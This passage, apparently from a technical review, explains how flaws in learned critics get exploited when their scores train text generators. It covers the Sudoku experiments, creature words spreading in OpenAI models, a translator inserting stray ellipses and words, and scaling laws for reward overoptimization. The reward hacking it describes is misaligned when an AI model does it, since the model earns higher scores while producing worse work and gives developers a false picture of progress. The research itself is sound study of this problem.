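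Cui and colleagues tested how well ComPaSS ranks possible colours, shapes and materials of common objects, and answers to open-ended questions. The table gives rank correlations with human or image-based data, where 100 is a perfect match. EVA-CLIP is a model trained on images and text, and Mistral is a language model.

| Test | Vera | ComPaSS with Mistral | ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
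| Colours (human ratings) | 58.9 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| Colours (from images) | 45.1 | 42.2 | 51.7 |
| Shapes | 30.3 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| Materials | 33.5 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Open-ended questions | 45.8 | 49.0 | 41.5 |

EVA-CLIP's lead on colours and shapes makes sense, because pictures of sheep show their colour even when captions don't mention it. The result for open-ended questions is less certain because there are only 55 of them in the test. On simple choices between two properties, ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP matched or beat a GPT-4 version from early 2024 on all four object tests. On shapes, for example, it scored 94.3% against GPT-4's 89.2%. Much newer models now exist, so this comparison is mainly of historical interest.

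ComPaSS is of limited use as a critic because it ranks alternatives without giving a threshold for accepting a single statement. It also scores a detail by how little the detail changes the meaning, so details that add nothing score highest. For example, "There is a penguin that is a bird" would probably score very well. A generator rewarded with this score could learn to state the obvious, much as a paraphraser rewarded only for similarity can learn to copy its input.

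### How far people agree about common sense

Annotators agree less than one might expect about what is plausible to common sense. Raters of GPT-3's statements agreed 90.5% of the time, but their low kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. When West and colleagues had people rate the smaller models' inferences, agreement was 88.7% and kappa was 0.47. The labels for *NovaCOMET* had a kappa of 0.32, measured on 200 examples. A score of 0.99 from a critic trained on such labels does not mean that 99 people in 100 would accept the statement.

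Bhagavatula and colleagues report that at least two of three raters chose the same label 92.5% of the time. The raters had four options (true, false, don't know and garbled), so at least two would have matched 62.5% of the time if all three had picked at random. With only two options, at least two of three raters always match. Bhagavatula and colleagues avoided kappa because most of their statements should be valid, and kappa can be misleadingly low in that case.

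Disagreement among raters limits how well any critic can match an individual rater. If each rater departs from the consensus independently and equally often, 90.5% agreement between two raters means that each departs from the consensus about 5% of the time. A critic that always gave the consensus answer would then match a single rater on only about 95% of statements. A higher figure on the same kind of data would suggest that the critic had learned that rater's habits.

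The benchmarks hide some of this disagreement because each question has one official answer. Cui and colleagues' open-ended test gives several answers to each question and records how strongly people prefer each one. When asked where farmers with newly harvested crops are, people prefer "farm" to "truck", but the farmers could well be in a truck. If this were a multiple-choice question, Vera's training data would label "truck" false. The multi-class loss would only require "farm" to score higher than "truck", which is reasonable, but the binary loss would push the score of "truck" toward zero.

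The annotators who labelled the I2D2 statements came from North America, and Bhagavatula and colleagues warn that the resulting "truths" mostly represent that culture. This is unlikely to affect judgments about whether a marble floats, but it may affect judgments about what counts as a normal friendship or a polite reply. On social questions like these, a critic can learn what one group of people finds plausible, and a generator trained on its scores will tend to produce what that group finds plausible.

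## How errors in the critic turn into rewards

The critics for paraphrase, neutrality and common sense all accept some bad texts. A false acceptance lets one bad text through when the critic only filters finished drafts. But when the critic's scores train the generator, each update raises the probability of texts that scored well, including those the critic overrates, so similar texts become more likely in later batches.

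Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a certain flaw, and the critic scores those drafts 1.0 and all others 0.5. Under the exact solution for a KL penalty, which weights each draft by e^(*r*/β), the flawed share rises to 13% with β = 0.1 and to 96% with β = 0.05. In general, if *p* is the flawed share and Δ is its advantage in score, then

$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)}=p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The share of drafts with the flaw grows slowly while the flaw is rare and fastest when half the drafts have it, so a developer who reads a few samples may notice nothing until the flaw is spreading quickly. Testing the critic on the original drafts does little to reveal the problem either, because only one in 1,000 of them has the flaw, which can therefore lower the critic's measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

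### Three flawed critics for Sudoku

Pang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a controlled experiment with small models. They chose Sudoku because a program can check the true quality of the output exactly. A valid 9×9 grid has no repeated digit in any row, column or 3×3 box. They wrote each grid as a string of 81 digits. The generator, which has 43,000 parameters, receives the first 36 to 80 digits and writes the rest. The critic is a classifier that estimates the probability that the finished grid is valid.

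Three critics, each trained on data with a different deliberate flaw, provided the scores used as rewards. Each generator had first learned to imitate valid grids, and training with these rewards included a KL penalty.

| Cause of the error | Flaw in the critic's training data | Critic's test accuracy | Average score of the generator's grids | Grids that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data | 500 invalid grids labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
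| Accidental correlation | Nearly all invalid grids repeat a digit in the last row | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Distribution shift | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

The figures for accidental correlation cover the first 1,500 training steps. If the scores had been well calibrated, more than 80% of the grids in every row would have been valid.

### Mislabelled data

The 500 mislabelled grids made up 0.05% of the million examples and were the only ones that ended in 7. They represent consistent mistakes by annotators, such as approving every long paragraph without reading it. After training, the critic accepted 1,000 out of 1,000 full-length invalid grids that ended in 7.

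The critic's test accuracy could not reveal this error, because the test grids came from the same mislabelled data. A random test set of 50,000 grids would contain about 25 invalid ones ending in 7, all labelled valid, so accepting them would count as correct.

The generator trained by reinforcement learning soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, because reinforcement learning favours patterns that the critic scores highly. A generator that only imitated the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Imitation reproduces a pattern about as often as it occurs in the examples, and only 0.1% of them ended in 7.

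The experiment is an extreme case, because the critic never saw a correctly labelled grid ending in 7, and real data would usually include some counterexamples. But the result shows that a critic's overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, in which the checker gave the wrong reward on a random 40% of mathematics questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without the errors. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, so they gave the model no pattern to learn.

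### Accidental correlation

A critic can also learn a misleading rule from correct labels. Pang and colleagues trained the second Sudoku critic on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all labelled correctly. Nine random digits are all different less than once in 1,000 tries (9!/9⁹ ≈ 0.0009), so checking the last row for repeats separates the two groups almost perfectly. Learning the other rules would have added little to the critic's accuracy on the training data.

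The generator learned to avoid repeats in the last row, but 92.8% of the grids without such repeats were invalid for some other reason. The critic gave these invalid grids an average score of 0.983 and the valid ones 0.999, so the generator got almost no extra reward for getting the rest of the grid right.

The same problem appeared in translation from Chinese to English. Experts marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation in a set, and a critic learned from these marks to predict whether each word was free of error. In that set, 98.3% of the ellipses were outside any marked error, so the critic gave ellipses scores close to 1. The reward for a translation was the sum of its words' scores, so each extra ellipsis raised it by nearly 1. By the end of training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU was 23.1 before reinforcement learning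 and did not exceed 21.0 in any run with it.

In another run, the generator kept inserting "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the critic's data and counted as correct about 95% of the time. It translated a sentence about evidence of Zika transmission as saying that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". Another generator favoured "in accordance with". Both are acceptable in many sentences, but the critic had not learned to penalise them where they made no sense.

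Pang and colleagues suspected that suppressing one such word would only bring out others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues similarly that correcting one bias in a chat system's reward model redirects the pressure to another. It cites evidence that preferences for long answers and for flattery are closely linked inside a reward model, and that a generator trained to exploit either preference also exploits the other more.

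Length is a common example of an accidental correlation. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that if long answers are over-represented among highly rated examples, a reward model may learn to prefer length regardless of quality. However, the correlation is partly legitimate because longer answers often contain more useful information, so a developer can't remove every cue of this kind without making the critic less accurate on ordinary texts.

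OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

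The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common and some of the resulting answers became training examples for later models. The company does not say whether a trained classifier or a prompted model supplied the reward. A single mention of a goblin does little harm, so the case is better evidence of how a habit spreads than of a serious loss of quality.

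### Distribution shift

The third Sudoku critic had correct labels and no misleading cue, but every grid in its training data ended in 1. It wrongly accepted only 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in other digits. If the 1 in 1,000 rate also holds for its test set, almost all of its 3.5% test error came from rejecting valid grids.

The training data did not determine how the critic would score a grid ending in 5. If the critic had rejected all such grids, the generator would have gained nothing by writing them. But a generator produces many kinds of unfamiliar text during training, and a high score for any one kind is enough to shift its output away from the texts the critic can judge.

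Pang and colleagues also trained a summariser to write summaries faithful to every article in a group, with a critic of faithfulness supplying the reward. The critic was 79% accurate, and the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. More than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had at most two tokens. The critic was not entirely wrong to reward them, since a nearly empty summary contains almost nothing that could be false. The lack of very short summaries in the critic's training data only partly explains the result, because the reward also had no term for covering the articles' content. Rewarding only neutrality or similarity of meaning likewise omits other qualities the text needs.

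Their last experiment used the similarity measure BLEURT to train a German-to-English translator. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-word sequences having appeared earlier in the same text. Very long translations were also rare. While the translator was being trained, its translations of long passages scored 42.7 on average when they were highly repetitive and 42.3 when they had little repetition, so BLEURT did not discourage repetition.

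Even with a strong KL penalty, the translator's overall BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 while its translations of long passages became more repetitive. The analysis of repetition covers only long passages, and nobody rated the translations by hand, so part of the gain may be real.

### Results with larger models

Pang and colleagues say their experiments show only that exploitation can happen. They used no large language models, did not test off-policy methods such as Q-learning, and did not measure how easily exploitation arises. They also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest critic score, and acknowledge that a stronger penalty may give a lower score but better text. These choices suit a demonstration, but they probably make exploitation more likely than in a carefully monitored project.

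Later experiments have found the same effect in larger models. The closest to a replication is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which added deliberate errors to an exact checker of arithmetic answers and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. One version of the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% after training with an error-free checker. The model had started writing Python code, which it could not run, and then giving an arbitrary number as the result.

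Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast by how good the answers containing the word already were. For a trigger *t*, let *S_t* be the answers that contain it and *A*\* an answer's true reward compared with other answers to the same question. The trigger's conditional advantage is

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^{*}(y)$$

Common triggers with a negative *C* tended to make accuracy collapse, while those with a positive *C* usually made it level off too early. Rare triggers with a positive *C* could still spread because the model learned them along with correct answers, but those with a negative *C* faded before the model could exploit them.

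The number of errors a checker made at the start did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted both slightly high and slightly low answers did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the second checker accepted fewer wrong answers. Rewarding errors in one direction probably taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended writing. They rewarded it with a language-model judge's scores plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation started latest where the feature had mostly appeared in poor answers early in training. Six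 cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern fits the results on arithmetic.

The damage also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test that uses medical conversations. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Generators can exploit a critic's errors even when nobody planted them. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined two leading critics of machine translation, xCOMET and MetricX, before training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. xCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation that should have been in Chinese. Training on such scores led models to copy the source sentence in some language pairs. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the language model judging it to accept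 wrong answers. The agent's developers had not planned this behavior, which is plausibly a case of distribution shift.

Better accuracy on a fixed test set does not prevent exploitation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a verifier of mathematics answers. Its precision on difficult cases rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But a generator trained with the improved verifier learned to exploit it and averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, while a generator trained with the original verifier averaged 57.3%.

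Both of those verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In the same study, generators did not exploit a classifier that gives its verdict directly. This is encouraging for purpose-trained critics, but the verifiers in that study could compare each answer with a known correct one. The Sudoku critics of Pang and colleagues also gave direct scores, but they had no correct answer to compare with, and generators exploited them.

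### Why some errors spread and others fade

False acceptances do not always increase during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a programming experiment in which weak tests accepted some incorrect programs. These false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.4 points but did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose an explanation based on how widely a checker accepts the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. They kept the number of checker errors constant at one accepted wrong answer per question and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

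Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The 16% is uncertain because one of the ten runs went badly wrong, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. But when the learning rate was tripled, the shared wrong answer became much more common in all ten runs.

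This happens because all the questions use the same model weights. Each time the critic accepts a wrong answer to one question, that answer becomes more likely on every question, and each rejection makes it less likely. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the wrong answer spreads if the share of questions on which the critic accepts it is greater than the share of the model's current answers that the critic accepts. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own parameters, sharing wrong answers between questions made almost no difference.

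This may help explain the Sudoku result, because ending in 7 earned a high score whatever digits came before it. The exact solution with a KL penalty preserves the original relative odds of two texts with equal scores. A generator that began with mostly valid grids should therefore have kept producing mostly valid grids, unless the invalid ones ending in 7 scored higher. Either the invalid grids did score higher, or the shared weights favoured an ending that worked for every grid, and the published results do not show which.

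### Exploitation without intent

A generator exploits a critic whenever the critic's score rises without the texts getting better. Words such as "gaming" and "hacking" also suggest that the generator knows the rules and chooses to break them, and Huang and colleagues describe a model that exploits patterns "to deceive the reward system". To intend deception, the generator would need some representation of the critic's mistake and would have to choose a text because it expected the critic to be wrong about it.

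The Sudoku generator almost certainly had no such representation. It received only a score for each grid and never saw the critic's weights, its training data, or a correct verdict, so it had no way to distinguish a deserved reward from a mistaken one. The update that made 7 more likely was the same kind that would have taught it to complete a grid correctly.

Developers can also create the incentive without knowing it, as OpenAI did with goblins. Not every adaptation to a critic's errors is exploitation. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly rejected all answers in English, Qwen learned to give correct answers in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic.

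Pang and colleagues avoid the term "reward hacking" because it can also mean changing the reward itself, for example by running code that alters the score. Their generators could only write text and had no way to modify the critic.

None of this rules out intent in much larger models, some of which can reason about how someone will grade their work. But the critic's score can rise while true quality falls whether or not the model intends it, so a developer cannot tell from those two measurements whether a model meant to mislead. Comparing the scores with careful judgements of the texts is enough to detect exploitation.

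## How quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues

Training against a fixed critic often improves a generator at first and then makes it worse. Early on, most high-scoring texts are good, so the generator improves by producing fewer obvious failures. Once those are rare, most of the remaining gain in score comes from texts that the critic overrates. A small example based on the KL-penalised objective shows both stages.

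### The optimum of the penalised objective

A short proof shows why the optimal generator weights each text's starting probability by e^(*r*/β). Call this generator π\* and let *Z* be the total of the weighted probabilities before rescaling. For any generator π, the objective then equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}),\qquad \pi^{*}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

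The term β log *Z* is the same for every generator. The KL divergence from π\* is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximises the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, the critic's score is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

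Suppose a paraphraser initially produces three kinds of draft. Valid drafts make up 70% of its output and score 0.9. Ordinary bad drafts make up 29.9% and score 0.1. The last 0.1% are bad drafts that the critic mistakenly scores 1.0. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the three shares by e⁹, e¹ and e¹⁰, or about 8,103, 2.7 and 22,026, before rescaling.

| Penalty β | Valid | Ordinary bad | Overrated bad | Mean critic score | KL from the start |
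|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 82.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.997 | 6.57 |

When β drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the mean score rises by less than 0.02 while the valid share falls by 17 points, so a developer who watched only the score would see a small improvement and miss the fall in validity.

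Two derivatives explain the turn. Let *q* be true quality, which is 1 for a valid draft and 0 for a bad one. As the penalty weakens,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$$

The variance and covariance are both taken over the texts that the generator currently writes. A variance can't be negative, so the mean score never falls. Quality rises only while better texts tend to score higher. They do at first, because valid drafts score much higher than ordinary bad ones. Once the ordinary bad drafts have almost disappeared, the main remaining difference in score is between valid drafts, at 0.9, and overrated bad drafts, at 1.0, so quality falls. The share of valid drafts peaks near β = 0.12.

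The fall depends on the overrated drafts scoring higher than the valid ones. If both scored 0.9, there would still be one overrated draft for every 700 valid ones, and the valid share would level off at 99.9%. The example also assumes that the starting model sometimes writes overrated drafts, since optimisation multiplies probabilities and cannot raise one that is zero. Making these drafts rarer gives only limited protection. If they made up 0.001% of the starting model's output, the valid share would still be 76% at β = 0.01, but only 4% at β = 0.007.

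Real training also differs in that it usually stops before reaching the optimum, and updates for one input also change the output for others. Real scores vary continuously, so there may be many kinds of overrated text rather than one.

### Best-of-n and its distance from the starting model

Best-of-n goes through the same two stages. In the example, the system returns an overrated draft if any of the *n* drafts is overrated. Otherwise, it returns a valid draft if there is one. The chance of a valid result is therefore 0.999ⁿ − 0.299ⁿ, which is 70% with one draft, 99.3% with six, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000.

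Researchers often use KL divergence to describe how far best-of-n has moved from the starting model. Suppose that all drafts have different scores and that none is likely to appear twice. If a share *u* of the starting model's drafts score below a given text, best-of-n multiplies that text's probability by about *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, because the other *n* − 1 drafts must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected texts gives

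$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for 10 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

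The error is small when every text is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no text has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With 1,000 drafts and a δ of one in a billion, that is about 0.002. Long answers are usually improbable enough, but paraphrases of a short sentence may not be if the paraphraser has only a few likely ways to reword it.

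### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of this rise and fall in quality. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised generators against the small critics and tracked the gold score. In most experiments, they used a generator with 1.2 billion parameters and applied no explicit KL penalty.

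They described the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With *R* as the gain in gold score and *a* and *b* as fitted coefficients, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

In both formulas, *a* sets the early gain and *b* the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the reinforcement-learning curve at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. The gain would fall to zero at *d* = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion drafts.

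Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. The prediction was successful, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

The same *d* corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore diverged much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal critic scores, the curves were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

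With larger critics, the gold score peaked higher and fell less afterwards. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for critics of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the critic grew. More training data also helped, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

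The gold model makes the measurement affordable but limits what it can show. Gao and colleagues did not measure the gold model's own errors in predicting what people want. The gold model and the small critics also share an architecture and may share some mistakes, so a generator that exploited a shared mistake would appear to have improved.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in a critic would make optimisation less effective, but it need not make quality fall. Suppose the critic's score is true quality *X* plus independent, normally distributed noise *N* with an average of zero, and *X* is also normally distributed. The expected quality of a text with score *c* is then

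$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+(c-\mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a text that scores two points above average can be expected to be one point above average in quality. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality. Because the measured gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise was of a different kind or that something else was involved. They expected the main cause to be that training moved the generator toward texts unlike those in the critic's data, which is one of the three causes of misplaced rewards that Pang and colleagues identified. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and quality can fall without unfamiliar texts. In the example of three kinds of draft, quality collapsed even though the starting model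 already wrote the overrated drafts.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why gains tend to follow the square root of KL. If the quality of the starting model's texts is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, no generator within a divergence of *K* can improve average quality by more than

$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2K}$$

For 1,000 drafts, *K* is about 5.9 and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. A perfect critic would come close to that limit, gaining about 3.2 by choosing the truly best draft.

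Aouad and colleagues add a second limit, which depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the critic. Ignoring constants, the achievable gain grows with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The generator can benefit from more optimisation while *K* is below log *M*. Beyond that point, the critic has too little information to direct further changes. Doubling the useful divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, and increases the gain by only about 41%.

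This limit caps how far quality can rise, but it doesn't imply that quality will later fall. In the proof, the critic scores each text at its correct expected quality given the data. With such a critic, mean score equals mean quality however strongly the generator favours high scores, so optimising past the limit neither improves nor reduces quality. Quality falls only if the critic is wrong on average about the texts the generator moves toward.

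To test how the gain depends on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For each critic, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. With the smallest critic size, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while *M* itself explained 57.1%. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer with the two larger sizes, but it was still only about a percentage point or less. They only selected or reweighted the starting model's drafts, so nobody has yet tested the data law on a generator whose weights change.

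### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall in quality has held up better than the exact formulas for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the generators' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, which is Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so these data cannot distinguish the two formulas. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true quality has at most one peak under best-of-n and two related methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that quality rises and then falls as *n* grows.

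Larger critics help less reliably than the first curves suggested. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a generator trained with a 7-billion-parameter critic raised its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter critic. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared critics with 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger critic gave better results on reasoning tasks, but the smaller did better on AlignBench, a benchmark of general helpfulness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

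A critic's accuracy does not fully determine how well it resists exploitation either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two critics with equal error on held-out comparisons resist exploitation equally well. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a counterexample while training language models to judge creative writing. They saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a generator. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better generator than a later version with 82.3%, as measured by a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

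### When a pair of rewards is hackable

The curves describe what happened in particular experiments. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect reward can rule out a fall altogether. They call two rewards hackable if there are two generators that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

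Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average values of a generator's output under the two rewards. If *J*₁ is the critic score and *J*₂ is true quality, moving from π to π′ raises the score but lowers the quality. The pair of rewards is unhackable if no such move exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, but becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 under this reward and is worth 1.9 to the owner, while a robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1.

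Text generators also choose their output at random, which makes the condition very strict. Suppose careful readers rate three drafts at 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and a critic scores them 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The critic ranks the drafts perfectly, so its AUROC is as high as possible. A generator that always writes the second draft has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.5. One that writes the first draft 70% of the time and the third 30% averages 0.7 on both, so training on the critic's scores would favour it even though its quality is lower.

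The main theorem generalises this to any set of generators that includes every small change to the probabilities of some generator. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its generators identically or if one reward gives every generator the same value. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to generators with nearly the highest possible score, because the limited set also includes every small change to some generator's probabilities.

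Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable rewards exist for finite sets of generators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result by adding the condition that the generators' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward can only keep the order, reverse it or make all the generators equal.

The theorem shows that some harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. It counts a pair of generators against a critic even if both are absurd and no training run would produce either. It also counts excellent texts that the critic scores too low, which matter less because training doesn't push the generator towards them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they suggest measuring how likely training is to produce such a pair of generators.

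The theorem does not strictly apply to real language models, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so cannot make every small change to their probabilities. But the network may still be able to make a harmful change, so good test results cannot prove a critic safe under unlimited optimisation.

### Do more capable generators exploit more?

A stronger generator should be better at finding a critic's errors, but also better at the task itself. The best-known evidence that the first effect outweighs the second comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, using nine deliberately imperfect rewards. As the models grew, true performance dropped with five of the nine rewards, and the drop was sudden with four of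 those five.

In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, but the real aim was a short commute. Smaller models let their cars merge onto the highway. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the passengers stuck. In the Atari game, larger models flew better and scored higher on both the reward and the real aim. Pan and colleagues wrote all nine rewards by hand and did not study text, so their results show that greater capability can increase exploitation, but they don't show how often this happens with a learned critic.

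Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between critic and gold scores was almost the same. They acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Raychev and colleagues compared four generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found that the effect of size depended on the type of judge. With judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the two smallest generators kept improving almost to the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest generator still reached the highest peak. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger generators reached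 higher gold scores but showed no similar pattern of earlier peaks.

The larger generators may have peaked earlier simply because they learned faster, moving further at each step, without being any more prone to exploit errors. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the gold model gave only verdicts, so it may have favoured verdict-only judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it rated the output from the generator trained with a verdict-only judge as better in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage of verdict-only judges.

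*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge gave all three similar scores, but a panel of three stronger models rated the larger generators' answers higher. Generators of every size exploited the judge, though the loss in quality was modest. On the panel's ratings, the final versions were between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best point in training.

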